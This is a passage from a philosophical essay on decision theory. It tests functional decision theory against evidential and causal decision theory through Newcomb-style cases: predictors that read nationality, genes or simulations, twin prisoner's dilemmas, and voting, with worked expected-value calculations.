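| EDT, certain that she is English | $0 | $1,000 |

The second row also gives the average winnings of the people who chose each way, so one-boxers are $799,000 richer on average. Yet among both the Scots and the English, two-boxers are $1,000 richer than one-boxers. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it arises here because most one-boxers are Scottish.

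A causal decision theorist will point out that the same reversal occurs in the ordinary Newcomb problem once we sort people by what the predictor expected them to do. She concludes that one-boxers' wealth is no reason to one-box in either problem. On FDT, the two problems differ because a prediction that comes from modelling the agent depends on the procedure's output, while nationality doesn't. So comparing Scots with Scots is the right way to find out what a choice is worth, but a functional decision theorist won't hold the prediction fixed while she considers a different choice.

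### When the agent knows the trait

The EDT agent changes her decision once she knows her nationality, as the last two rows of the table show. Her act was evidence about the box only because it was evidence about her nationality, so once she is certain of her nationality, her act gives no further evidence about the box. A commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* noted that an English person who one-boxes has no chance of finding the million, so an EDT agent might two-box as well.

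The agent also has to know how the predictor treats her group. Neal criticises a published story in which an oracle asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy, then predicts that she will two-box. Her classmates have just jeered at a contestant who took one box. Before choosing, the student can work out that her own box is empty, so Neal denies that this is a Newcomb problem.

Suppose instead that the agent knows she is Scottish and knows that one of the two nations one-boxes 90% of the time and the other 10%, but doesn't know which is which. The predictor does know, and fills the box for members of the nation that usually one-boxes. If she one-boxes, she should be 90% sure that Scots are the one-boxers and that her box is full. Her expected payoffs are again $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, even though she knows her nationality. Neal shows more generally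 that the correlation can persist when people know their category but not how its members tend to choose.

An EDT agent also keeps one-boxing if she has a small doubt about her nationality. With the figures in the table, an agent who is 99% sure that she is Scottish expects about $998,900 from one-boxing and $917,700 from two-boxing. She switches to two-boxing only when she is about 99.99% sure.

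Some evidential decision theorists have tried to get the same result for an agent who doesn't know the trait but does know her own mind. This is the tickle defence, which Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, credits to Richard Jeffrey and Eells. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. An agent who notices the desire (the "tickle") has already had the bad news, and actually smoking adds nothing to it. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes the argument in terms of probabilities. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, C the common cause and A the act:

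P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

For someone with given beliefs and desires, then, having the lesion makes smoking no more likely. It follows that smoking makes the lesion no more likely either, and so it doesn't raise the probability of cancer:

P(cancer | A and T) = P(cancer | T)

An EDT agent who knows T therefore smokes. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes Eells's condition that she keep track of her deliberation and know what her beliefs and desires are.

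The defence also applies to nationality if nationality works in the same way. Perhaps Scots one-box because they grow up disliking any appearance of greed. An agent who doesn't feel this dislike can infer before choosing that she is probably English, and her choice gives her no further evidence of her nationality.

But the trait might influence her choice by affecting which decision theory she follows, rather than through her beliefs and desires. Eells thought this couldn't happen among rational people, and the philosopher Arif Ahmed argued it couldn't happen in any realistic version of the smoking lesion. Ahmed reasoned that if the lesion makes people smoke, it must do so even among people who have never heard that smoking is a sign of it. EDT and CDT recommend the same choice to these people, so the lesion can't work by making them prefer one theory over the other.

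Neal replies with a story in which everyone wants to smoke and everyone knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but smokers still get cancer more often. The lesion must then affect how people reason, and they can't detect it in advance from their desires. This seems closer to the nationality case than Ahmed's version does. Scots and English people all want the money and all know the payoffs, so if they choose differently, they probably reason differently. For the tickle defence to work here, the agent would have to know how she reasons as well as what she wants.

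The defence also makes an EDT agent two-box in the ordinary Newcomb problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a note, which is a drawback for anyone who was attracted to EDT because it favours one-boxing. And it may not make EDT and CDT agree in every problem. Huttegger replaced the assumption that agents know their own minds with a model of how they come to know them as they deliberate. Khan found that this model needs further, questionable assumptions to make the theories agree in the problem where Death predicts which city a man will be in.

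### A passport left unopened

The EDT agent's change of mind looks odd if her passport is lying shut on the table, because she knows she would take both boxes whichever nationality she found in it. The philosopher John Pollock, whose argument Neal recounts, imagined a predictor who bases predictions on a gene and an agent who can take a genetic test before she chooses. The agent would two-box whatever the result, so Pollock concluded that she should two-box without the test.

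Ahmed answers that she faces a different problem after the test. Before the test, her choice is a symptom of what is in the box, but afterwards it isn't, so different choices can be rational. He says that anyone who assumes otherwise from the start is assuming that EDT is wrong.

Ahmed is right that Pollock's argument won't move a committed evidential decision theorist. But on the illustrative figures, she would pay up to $399,000 to keep her passport shut, although opening it can't remove any money from the box. With the passport shut, she expects $900,000 from one-boxing. If she opens it, she will take both boxes, and she expects only $501,000 because she has a 50% chance of being Scottish. (This assumes that opening a passport is not itself evidence of being Scottish or English.) Her willingness to pay seems a good reason to doubt the $900,000 estimate.

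### Whether the statistics apply to her

The $900,000 also depends on the assumption that the agent is like a person drawn at random from the two populations. The 90% and 10% describe how Scots and English people choose by whatever methods they use, and she may know that hers is different.

Yudkowsky and Soares raise this problem for the smoking lesion. If Eve, their EDT agent, lives among people who all follow EDT, none of them smokes, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion. For her beliefs to be accurate, she would have to live among people who decide differently from her and not know that they do. They write that the scenario gives Eve false probabilities.

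An FDT agent in the nationality case is in a similar position. FDT leads her to two-box whether she is Scottish or English. Suppose two in every hundred people in each country follow FDT, and half of these FDT agents are Scottish. If she knows this, her two-boxing is no evidence of where she comes from, and she should expect $501,000 from it. The figure of $101,000 is low because of how other people choose. If FDT were more common in one country, knowing that she follows it would change her value of s, but the change would come before she chose and be the same for both options.

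An EDT agent who knew that she followed EDT could reason in the same way. If her theory would lead her to the same choice in either country, her choice is no evidence of her country, and she should two-box. The disagreement between EDT and FDT in the table therefore depends on the EDT agent not knowing that she follows EDT.

But being unusual does not by itself remove the correlation. Neal calculated what participants should believe when a predictor is right 70% of the time overall but they know something about themselves that it doesn't. In one example, a participant belongs to a subgroup that makes up a fifth of the population. Her probability that the predictor is right about her falls to about 56%, still above the 50.05% at which an EDT agent one-boxes. The correlation disappears only if her way of deciding would lead to the same choice whichever group she came from.

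### Nationality as an input to a policy

An agent can take her nationality into account without having any control over it. Suppose that she has to settle on a policy before she opens her passport. There are four possible policies, and with a 50% chance of being Scottish they are worth:

| If Scottish | If English | Chance of being Scottish | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 50% | $500,000 |
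| One-box | Two-box | 50% | $500,500 |
| Two-box | One-box | 50% | $500,500 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 50% | $501,000 |

The policy in the second row begins "if Scottish, one-box". Adopting it determines what she does if she sees a Scottish passport, but doesn't make a Scottish passport any more likely. The third column would vary only if what she saw depended on her policy, as it can when a predictor arranges what she sees.

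MacAskill overlooks this use of a trait in an example about sandwiches. Demski had told him that FDT should do well by the probabilities an agent starts with, before she observes anything. MacAskill responded with the example of someone who used to think she preferred avocado to hummus, then tried both and found she prefers hummus. He objected that by her starting probabilities she should order avocado, which is absurd.

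Demski replied that the best policy, even by her original probabilities, is to order whichever she turns out to like. Liking hummus and liking avocado are different inputs, and a policy can give a different order for each. She gets the right sandwich without choosing which one she likes.

Another commenter pointed out that people come to like what they eat often, so ordering avocado now might give her a taste for it later. Her order would then affect her future tastes, but the taste she has when she orders would still be upstream of the order.

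## Telling a prediction of the choice from a sign that goes with it

Nationality is an easy case, because nobody thinks a choice between boxes could determine where someone comes from. MacAskill's other two predictors, which use the agent's past conduct and her favourite colour, are harder to classify. A predictor might also read her genes, find out who taught her, or run a simulation of her. Any of these methods can beat chance, so the agent can't tell them apart by looking at who chose what and who found the million. She has to ask how the predictor made its guess. Two tests help, but neither is reliable in every case.

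### Keep the trait and change the choice

Vaniver advised one-boxing only if the predictor uses features the agent can control, since the point of one-boxing is to make the predictor more likely to fill the opaque box.

She can apply the advice with a fixed-trait test, supposing that her procedure had returned the other choice while the trait stayed the same, and asking whether the prediction would have been different. Another commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* had a similar idea, and asked how easily the agent can make the predictor wrong. If the predictor expects Scots to one-box, a Scot can make it wrong by taking both boxes. She can't make an accurate simulation wrong, because if she two-boxes, the simulation did too.

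An outsider could observe the difference. In the earlier illustration, 90% of Scots and 10% of the English one-box, so a predictor who goes by passports is right 90% of the time. If half of the people in each country work out what the predictor is doing and start to two-box, only 45% of Scots still one-box and 95% of the English two-box, so the predictor's accuracy drops to 70%. If everyone works it out and two-boxes, accuracy drops to 50%. A predictor who models how people reason would account for their change of mind and remain as accurate as before.

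A test that didn't involve supposing a different output would be convenient. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, considers two such tests and rejects both. In one, the agent asks what she would expect to find in the box if she learned that her procedure was disposed to one-box. But suppose that a gene inclines people to two-box and the predictor looks only for the gene. Learning that she was a one-boxer would make her think that she lacked the gene and that her box was full, so she would one-box. This is the kind of verdict FDT was supposed to avoid.

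She might then count only what she would learn about other algorithms, since a gene isn't an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog responds with a case in which an algorithm checks people for a lesion and, when it finds one, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Under the amended rule, she shouldn't smoke, although her choice has no more influence on the lesion than before.

Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT needs a measure of how one algorithm bears on another that isn't based on how well their outputs correlate or on irrelevant similarities, and doubts that any such measure exists. The fixed-trait test doesn't provide one, but it does show what is wrong with the rule about algorithms. Although the lesion checker is an algorithm, it takes the lesion as its input, so it gives the same result for anyone with a lesion, whatever their decision procedure returns.

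The fixed-trait test gets harder to use when the trait is more detailed. If we hold one gene fixed, the agent can still choose differently. But if the predictor has a complete scan of her brain and we hold every connection in it fixed, we may have fixed her choice too, and then she couldn't have the same brain and choose differently. In that case, we need to look at how the predictor uses the scan. It might look for a fold in the cortex that most one-boxers happen to have, and then the fold is only a sign that goes with the choice, as a passport could be. Or it might trace how her brain would work through the problem, and then its prediction depends on where her reasoning leads.

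### What a binding promise is worth

The other test uses the binding commitments that came up with the smoking lesion, for which Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the philosopher Simon Burgess (2004). It asks what a CDT agent would pay to tie her own hands in advance, and we can work out the price. Suppose that the predictor models her with accuracy a and that she will two-box unless something binds her. If she signs a promise to one-box, she expects a × $1,000,000. If she doesn't, she expects (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. So the promise is worth

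(2a − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

At 99% accuracy this comes to $979,000. With a predictor who reads only passports, the promise is worth −$1,000.

A causal decision theorist can use this commitment test without accepting anything about mathematical functions, because it involves only ordinary causation. One of MacAskill's commenters wanted to define FDT this way, so that the right act in any problem is whatever an agent built as CDT recommends would do. In Newcomb's problem, that act is one-boxing, because someone who builds an agent to face the problem causes both the agent's choice and the prediction of it, and CDT therefore recommends building a one-boxer. Casper's definition, which imagines a designer, is similar.

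The promise helps only if she signs it before the events that the predictor uses as evidence, which may happen long before the prediction. If the predictor goes by her last hundred games, a promise she signs this morning is useless, even if the predictor won't look at the record until noon. She would have needed to sign it before the first of those games.

In some problems, an agent can't influence the other party's choice, however early she acts. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does. They are in separate rooms and can't communicate. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's, with the twin's choice in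 place of the prediction.

If the twin is a copy of the agent, the agent could have signed a promise to cooperate before the copying, and the twin would have inherited it. But if the twin grew up on the far side of the universe, like the alien calculator, and came to reason the same way independently, nothing the agent signs, however early, affects the twin. To a CDT agent, a promise to cooperate is therefore worth −$1,000, the same as a promise to one-box in the nationality case. An FDT agent cooperates anyway, because her choice and the twin's are outputs of the same function.

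The commitment test can also fail in the other direction. A predictor might check only a public register of signed promises. A CDT agent would pay a great deal to get her name on it. But if she hasn't signed and the register has closed, one-boxing gains her nothing, because the predictor never considered how she would decide.

So a CDT agent's willingness to pay is good evidence, but not proof, that a prediction follows the output. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent who could rewrite herself would stop following CDT in future dilemmas but keep following it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way. They count this against CDT. Burgess and the philosopher James Joyce accept it and hold that it can be rational to change one's policy over time in this way.

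A proposal from July 2026 would separate the two halves of that dispute by recasting theories like FDT as "commitment theory". Its author asks readers to promise now that they will always do whatever it would have been good to have promised beforehand. Someone who keeps this promise one-boxes, and she refuses to pay a blackmailer who makes threats only when he predicts that they will work. The author claims that her choices will match those of an FDT agent, but she doesn't have to call them rational. Decision theory would remain the study of which acts are rational, while commitment theory would study how people should bind themselves to acts that aren't. MacAskill prefers a similar view. He would use CDT to assess characters as well as acts, so that defecting can be the right act even though the right sort of person cooperates.

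According to commitment theory, the problem of promises made too late hardly arises for human beings, because nobody has been predicting us closely enough for it to matter that we hadn't yet made the general promise. That seems fair. The distant twin case is harder. Before the agent can decide what to promise, she needs to know how a similar agent's behaviour goes with hers. Commitment theory leaves that question to ordinary decision theory and suggests that EDT can handle it. But an EDT agent with an unopened passport might again confuse a sign with a prediction, this time when deciding what to promise. She might take her own willingness to promise as a sign that she is Scottish, and so promise to one-box in the nationality case.

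### From a gene to a simulation

Here is how the two tests classify the predictors mentioned so far, with the independent twin added for comparison.

| What the prediction rests on | Would it change if the output changed? | Would a CDT agent pay to bind herself? |
|---|---|---|
| A gene | No | No |
| A professor who two-boxed | No, unless professor and student use the same procedure | No |
| Her favourite colour | Only if the predictor also considers how she will handle the temptation | Only if the predictor would take the promise into account |
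| Her past conduct | Yes, if the same procedure treated the earlier choices alike | Yes, if she can sign before the record begins |
| A simulation of her | Yes | Yes, if she can sign before the simulation runs |
| An independent twin's choice | Yes | No |

The gene, like the lesion, stays upstream even if it works by shaping how she reasons.

In Bentham's Bulldog's example of a sign that merely goes with two-boxing, a predictor finds out whether the agent had a professor who two-boxed. FDT recommends that she take both boxes. The professor chose years ago, and no commitment she signs can change that choice. FDT's recommendation would be different if she had learned her whole way of deciding from the professor, so that the professor's choice was an output of the same procedure. The professor would then be like the twin, and the commitment test would miss the connection.

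MacAskill's description of the favourite colour doesn't say how the predictor uses the agent's love of green, which she needs to know. The predictor knows her favourite colour, has painted the transparent box green, and expects her to "struggle" to leave it. If the predictor has simply found that people take boxes in colours they like, her fondness for green settles the prediction. Even if she is unusually good at resisting green boxes, the predictor will still have left the opaque box empty, and resisting will lose her $1,000. But the word "struggle" suggests that the predictor has considered whether she will resist. If it would have made a different prediction for someone who likes green but reasons her way past the temptation, it is modelling her choice, however roughly.

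A record of conduct unrelated to boxes, such as how often she has paid her taxes late, might also predict her choice. If it does so for reasons that have little to do with how she thinks about boxes, the record is only a sign that goes with the choice.

### Two predictors who never disagree

An early version of Bentham's Bulldog's post had a case meant to show that sorting predictors this way is arbitrary. A gene correlates 99.9% with two-boxing. In one scenario, the predictor checks for the gene, puts $3,000 in the opaque box if the agent lacks it, and otherwise leaves the box empty. In the other, the predictor runs a simulation that is 99.9% accurate and errs only on the people who choose against their genes. The two predictors therefore always make the same prediction. Bentham's Bulldog said that FDT recommends two-boxing with the gene reader and one-boxing with the simulator, and found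 this absurd.

Several readers replied that FDT recommends two-boxing in both scenarios. Suppose the agent has the gene. If she two-boxes, the simulation predicted two-boxing. If she one-boxes, she has chosen against her gene, so she is one of the people the simulation gets wrong, and it still predicted two-boxing. The prediction is the same whatever her procedure returns, so the simulator is equivalent to a gene test.

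The readers are right if the pattern of errors would hold whatever she chose, but the pattern could also be a coincidence. Suppose that 1,000 people with the gene have faced the simulator, and that 999 two-boxed and one took only the opaque box. The simulation got the 999 right by following their reasoning, and a fault in the machine made it wrongly predict two-boxing for the last person. Among these people its predictions agree perfectly with the gene. Yet if one of the 999 had reasoned her way to one-boxing, the simulation would very probably have done so too. On this reading FDT does treat the predictors differently. The current version of the post omits the case but still objects that, according to FDT, it matters which of two perfectly correlated predictive processes someone uses.

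A causal decision theorist can hardly object to treating two correlated things differently. She might have two lamps that have always gone on and off together, one wired to a switch in her hand and the other on a timer that has so far happened to match. She flips the switch to light the wired lamp, knowing that this does nothing to the other. The perfect correlation gives her no reason to treat the lamps alike. Only an evidential decision theorist can say that the correlation is all that matters, and Bentham's Bulldog leans towards causal decision theory.

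She can check the lamps by flipping the switch at an odd moment. An experimenter could test the predictors in a similar way, by picking carriers of the gene at random and persuading them to one-box before the predictor examined them. The gene reader would still predict two-boxing, while a working simulation would now predict one-boxing. This result would show that the simulation's predictions track how people reason. FDT's supporters also need to know what would have happened if one person's procedure, left as it was, had returned something else, and the experiment wouldn't show that.

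### Evidential and functional Newcomb problems

If these tests are roughly right, many predictors fail them. MacAskill thinks nearly all do, because they neither run the agent's algorithm nor represent it. He argues that FDT will therefore treat the link between prediction and choice as a mere correlation and recommend two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems. He adds that extending the theory to similar algorithms wouldn't help, since a predictor who knows only whether the agent is English or Scottish isn't running anything similar either. A supporter could insist that the prediction still depends on the agent's decision in the relevant sense. But MacAskill says that nobody can check this without an account of that sense, and that FDT without one is only a "promissory note".

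Demski replied by distinguishing evidential from functional Newcomb problems. In an evidential problem, the agent's act is evidence about what is in the box. In a functional one, the contents depend on what her decision procedure returns. The usual version is both, but the nationality case is only evidential for an agent who hasn't seen her passport. Yudkowsky and Soares already accept that some problems are only functional, such as the version with two transparent boxes, where she can see the million before she chooses and her act gives her no new evidence about it. Demski therefore finds it natural that other problems should be only evidential, and thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer not to one-box in those.

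This answers the charge of inconsistency. If MacAskill counts every case in which the predictor beats chance, he is including evidential Newcomb problems, and FDT doesn't recommend one-boxing in all of those. But the simplest argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers leave richer, and they leave richer in the nationality case too. A functional decision theorist who two-boxes there can't use that argument anywhere. She has to say that two-boxers in the ordinary problem would have been richer if their procedures had returned "one-box", and someone who doubts her graph has no reason to grant that.

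MacAskill's "vast majority" is also hard to evaluate, because he counts methods of prediction regardless of how often people use them or how well they work. Crude signs are common, but few would predict a choice between boxes with 99% accuracy, especially once people understood how the signs worked. If a predictor stays that accurate with people who know its method and want to prove it wrong, it probably has some access to their reasoning.

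Demski shared the intuition that FDT two-boxes more often than it should, and pointed to simple formal models in which theories of this type fail on problems known as "Agent Simulates Predictor". In these problems the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out the prediction before she chooses. She then treats it as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this in general terms, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The formal theory two-boxes here even though the prediction is about her choice itself. Demski thinks a better account of logical dependence will have to handle these problems. He would start with strong predictors, where one-boxing is fairly easy to secure, and extend the account to weaker ones later.

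### A predictor who sometimes reads the passport

Real predictors may use both kinds of evidence. Suppose that with probability w the predictor models the agent's procedure, with accuracy a, and otherwise reads her passport and pays Scots. Let s be her probability of being Scottish. Then

EU(one-box) = w × a × $1,000,000 + (1 − w) × s × $1,000,000

EU(two-box) = w × (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + (1 − w) × s × $1,000,000 + $1,000

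The term with s is the same in both lines, so it drops out when she compares them. She should one-box if

w × (2a − 1) × $1,000,000 > $1,000

With a = 99%, w must be above about 0.00102, or roughly one chance in 980. The same figure came up earlier for an agent who was unsure whether the predictor was modelling her at all. The calculation is the same whether the predictor picks its method at random or the agent merely doesn't know which method it uses.

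| Accuracy when modelling her | One-box if the chance of modelling is above |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.102% |
| 90% | 0.125% |
| 75% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 0.5% |
| 51% | 5% |
| 50.1% | 50% |

This formula helps assess another of MacAskill's objections. He writes that FDT treats predictions very differently from statistical regularities, but that there is no sharp line between the two. He imagines a physical process, S, that tends to make people one-box and also puts money in their opaque boxes. FDT recommends two-boxing in this case. He then supposes that another person looks at S and adds the money instead if S is going to make the agent one-box. MacAskill presumes that FDT's supporters will now want to one-box, because somebody is making a prediction, and he thinks that adding this person shouldn't matter. He also imagines intermediate cases, in which the person understands only half of what he is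 doing, or none of it. In a second version, S itself gradually becomes more complicated until it resembles a predictor. Somewhere along the way, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing.

Vaniver argued that there is no switch in the first version and FDT recommends two-boxing throughout, because S is upstream of the agent's decision whether or not someone looks at it. This seems right as long as the onlooker treats S as a sign. But if S is most of her brain and the onlooker traces what it will do, he has begun to model her, whether or not he understands her reasoning. A clerk who runs her reasoning step by step from a manual may have no idea what it is for, but his result still depends on hers.

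Several commenters also denied that a jump in the advice would be a defect. Vaniver gave the example of someone choosing between two hotels. If the cheaper one raises its price a penny at a time, at some point she abruptly books the other. Someone deciding whether to buy insurance will likewise switch from declining to buying as the risk slowly grows. Any rule that picks the option with the highest value must switch somewhere when the values change smoothly. Another commenter applied this to MacAskill's case by varying the probability that the agent faces the smoking lesion rather than Newcomb's problem.

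With the mixed predictor, a small change in w can reverse the recommended choice while changing the expected values only slightly. Let s be 50% and a be 99%. If w is 0.1%, one-boxing is worth $500,490 and two-boxing $500,510. If w rises to 0.11%, one-boxing is worth $500,539 and two-boxing $500,461, so an agent who still two-boxed would lose only $78 on average.

Demski added that CDT switches in the same way. Suppose there is some chance that the opaque box is still empty and that an assistant will put the million in after the agent chooses, provided that she one-boxes. CDT recommends two-boxing if that chance is below 0.1% and one-boxing if it is above it, so a slight change in the chance could reverse the recommendation.

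The value of w at which FDT switches to one-boxing also depends on the stakes. In Bentham's Bulldog's version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds at most $2,000, so with a 99% accurate model, one-boxing is worthwhile only if w is above 51%. The same process could therefore justify one-boxing for a million dollars and two-boxing for $2,000, so there is no fixed degree of sophistication at which a process becomes a predictor and FDT's recommendation changes.

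These replies work for an agent who is unsure which of two well-defined processes she faces. But a process halfway along MacAskill's series is something in between, rather than a full model of her with probability one half, and she may know exactly what it is. To use the formula, she would have to replace w × (2a − 1) with a more general quantity, the chance that the box is full supposing that her procedure returns "one-box" minus the chance supposing that it returns "two-box". With the usual payoffs, she should one-box if this difference is more than 0.001.

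For some intermediate processes, the difference is fairly easy to estimate. If the predictor is a program that models only the first few steps of her reasoning, a programmer could feed it many different ways of deciding and count how often its answer follows theirs. With a million dollars at stake, the agent doesn't need a precise figure, because any difference above a tenth of a percent is enough to settle her choice. Only the process at the bottom of the series, which nobody designed and which resembles her reasoning in some respects but not others, poses a problem. If there is a definite difference but she doesn't know it, she can average over her uncertainty as usual. If there is no definite difference, she has nothing to average over, and FDT gives her no advice. MacAskill suspects that this is her situation even with a full simulation, because he doubts there is any fact about whether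 two physical processes are running the same algorithm.

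## Deciding who else runs the same procedure

If MacAskill is right that no fact settles which algorithm a physical process runs, the problem affects how FDT treats other people as well as predictors. According to FDT, an agent's output affects what other people do only if they run her procedure or one linked to it, so she has to decide who those people are before she can evaluate her choice. This is easy for an exact copy of her but much harder for fellow citizens, who share some influences with her and not others.

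### From a twin to a stranger

The psychological twin in the prisoner's dilemma is the easy case because Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that both players know they reason alike. The table shows the agent's payoffs.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Carl defects because defecting pays $1,000 more in either column. His twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000. Fiona expects her twin to reach the same answer she does, so she compares only the top left cell with the bottom right one, and cooperates.

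Fiona isn't being generous. She would defect against an opponent whose choice had nothing to do with hers, and with a real opponent she would usually be unsure. Let r be her probability that the opponent runs her procedure. Otherwise, she thinks, the opponent will cooperate with some probability c whatever Fiona does. Then

EU(cooperate) = r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × c × $1,000,000

EU(defect) = (1 − r) × c × $1,000,000 + $1,000

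The term with c is the same in both lines, so she should cooperate if r is above 0.1%. The threshold is low because of the stakes, as it was with the predictor who sometimes reads passports.

In Neal's version of the dilemma, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other, and each can switch it at the last minute to a payment of $1,000 to herself. Neither knows much about how the other decides, but Alice's own choice is some evidence about Sue's. If Alice's knowledge of embezzlers is roughly equivalent to having watched ten of them, five of whom cooperated, then cooperating would raise her estimate that Sue cooperates to about 54.5%, and defecting would lower it to about 45.5%. That difference is easily enough for EDT to recommend cooperating. By Neal's calculation, EDT would keep recommending it until Alice's knowledge was equivalent to about 1,000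 observed cases.

Neal thinks she should defect. Sue isn't modelling Alice, and her choice predicts Alice's no better than it predicts any other embezzler's. If we paired embezzlers at random, cooperators would end up $1,000 poorer on average than defectors. Cooperators could end up richer if embezzlers belonged to groups with different rates of cooperation and always faced someone from their own group. Even then Neal would defect, because nobody controls which group she belongs to.

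This repeats the reply about nationality and has the same gap. Alice doesn't control which group she belongs to, but the group's rate of cooperation might depend on a procedure she shares with its other members. Neal's averages can't rule this out, but they do limit how many members could share her procedure. If 60% of a group cooperates and 40% defects in the same situation, the members aren't all running one procedure on one input, and at most 60% can be running the same procedure as a given cooperator. A functional decision theorist should therefore be wary of assuming that she shares a procedure with a whole group when its members choose differently.

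The closest thing most people have to a twin is their own future self. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who values getting fit at $1,000,000, which would take a few dozen visits to the gym, and values skipping a visit at $1,000. Carl always skips, because going today is neither necessary nor sufficient to make him go later. Fiona goes. If this week's decision doesn't differ from next week's in any relevant way, she should expect to keep making whichever choice she makes today.

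The answer depends on what counts as "relevant". If Fiona stays at home because she has sprained her ankle, this has little bearing on what she will do when it heals. But if she stays at home because she doesn't feel like going, she will have the same reason next week. This suggests that she can look for other people who run her procedure by asking which considerations are deciding her choice, and who else's choice they will decide in the same way.

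### Ten voters and an electorate

With more people, a single agent who runs a different procedure can spoil the result. In another example from Yudkowsky and Soares, each of ten agents decides whether to spend $1,000 to get to a voting booth, and receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. They argue that if all ten follow CDT, and all know it, none will vote unless already convinced that the others will. Ten FDT agents will vote because they can see that they will all make the same decision, and each ends up with $999,000 instead of nothing.

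Carl would vote if he gave the other nine more than a 0.1% chance of all voting, so "convinced" is too strong. If he thinks that they will decide independently, a 47% chance that each will vote is enough. So CDT permits both a good outcome in which everybody votes and a bad one in which nobody does, depending on what the voters expect of one another. If Fiona knows that the others run her procedure, she doesn't need a prior expectation about whether they will vote.

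But she does need to know that, or at least to think it fairly likely. Suppose that each of the other nine runs her procedure with probability r, independently of the rest, and otherwise stays at home. Voting is then worth

r⁹ × $1,000,000 − $1,000

At r = 50% this is a gain of $953, and at 40% it is a loss of $738. She needs a more than 46% chance of a shared procedure with each of the nine people, whereas a 0.1% chance was enough against one opponent.

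Large elections don't need everyone to vote, and a single vote hardly ever decides them. Topper argues that FDT still gives people a straightforward reason to vote, because when an FDT agent imagines staying home, she imagines other voters staying home too. Topper connects this to the familiar retort that if everyone thought a vote was pointless, nobody would vote.

The argument assumes that the voters whose decisions match hers support the same candidate. Neal describes a case where they don't. A voter is tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. She supports the liberal candidate. Conscientious people share a distinctive way of deciding whether to vote, so her decision is evidence about theirs, and most of them support the conservative. EDT therefore recommends that she stay at home, because voting would be evidence that her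 opponents are voting too. Neal finds this bizarre and counts it against EDT.

An FDT voter can't simply dismiss this. If conscientious people merely resemble her in how often they vote, she can ignore them. But if they use the same reasoning she does, her decision to vote brings out more opponents than allies, and FDT would have her stay at home too. Adopting a rule that applies only to liberals doesn't help if conservatives who think as she does will adopt the equivalent rule for conservatives. So Topper's argument works for a voter who shares her way of deciding mostly with people who share her politics, but it gives her a reason to stay at home if she shares it mostly with her opponents.

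### What Scots have in common

Fellow Scots resemble the agent in how they decide more than strangers do, but less than a twin would. The commenter who denied that a decision procedure controls nationality made an exception for a Scotland known for following FDT. Demski gave a milder example in his notes on a draft of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose a Scottish agent two-boxes partly because of a fairy tale that a tenth of Scots read as children. If she had one-boxed instead, that tenth might well have one-boxed too. Demski added that this link is far weaker than a simulation, and that a 10% change may be too small to alter the prediction.

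Whether it is too small depends on the predictor's rule. In what Neal calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes one prediction for a whole population and fills everyone's opaque box if more than half of them would one-box. Suppose the predictor applies this rule to Scots, and the readers of the fairy tale all choose as the agent does.

| Other Scots who one-box (as a share of all Scots) | If her procedure returns "two-box" | If it returns "one-box" |
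|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% one-box, boxes empty | 40% one-box, boxes empty |
| 45% | 45% one-box, boxes empty | 55% one-box, boxes full |
| 60% | 60% one-box, boxes full | 70% one-box, boxes full |

In the middle row she gets $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. In the other two rows her output doesn't affect what is in the boxes, so one-boxing costs her $1,000.

If she doesn't know how the other Scots choose, she should one-box when the chance that her group is decisive is above 0.1%. Suppose she considers every share of one-boxers among them, from 0% to 90% of all Scots, equally likely. Her group is decisive if the share is between 40% and 50%. The chance of that is one in nine, so one-boxing is worth about $110,000 more on average than two-boxing. If she again considered every share equally likely, a group of about one Scot in a thousand would be large enough to justify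 one-boxing. A reliable poll that put that share at 30% would remove her reason to one-box.

The commenter's exception is the extreme case, in which more than half of all Scots run her procedure on this question. The others then can't outvote them, so she gets the million if and only if the procedure returns "one-box".

She is Scottish in every row of the table, so her output can change only what being Scottish is a sign of. A pupil in school uniform can have a similar effect through ordinary causes. She didn't choose the uniform, but if she and her classmates steal from a shop, the shopkeeper will learn to distrust anyone who wears it. The Scot's choice, however, comes too late for the predictor to learn from it. It can matter only because other Scots, whose choices the predictor did take into account, were running the same procedure she is running.

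For this to work, the predictor's rule has to be based on what Scots do. If the predictor pays Scots because someone's will requires it, the output of their decision procedure doesn't affect what is in the boxes. Then even if every Scot follows FDT, they should all two-box, and it would be false that Scots tend to one-box. If most Scots follow FDT and understand their situation, they will one-box only if the predictor's treatment of them depends on how they choose.

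Neal would two-box in all these cases, as in the town of Norwegians and Italians. Another of his examples is set in Toronto, where the participants know that either 80% or 20% of the city one-boxes. Someone who thinks she is a typical Torontonian should be 80% confident that the majority chooses as she does. They might choose alike because of the climate, shared genes, or a book that she and many others bought from a local shop. Neal points out that nobody can taunt the two-boxers here for being poor, because if anyone in Toronto finds a million dollars, everyone does, and the two-boxers are always $1,000 richer than the one-boxers.

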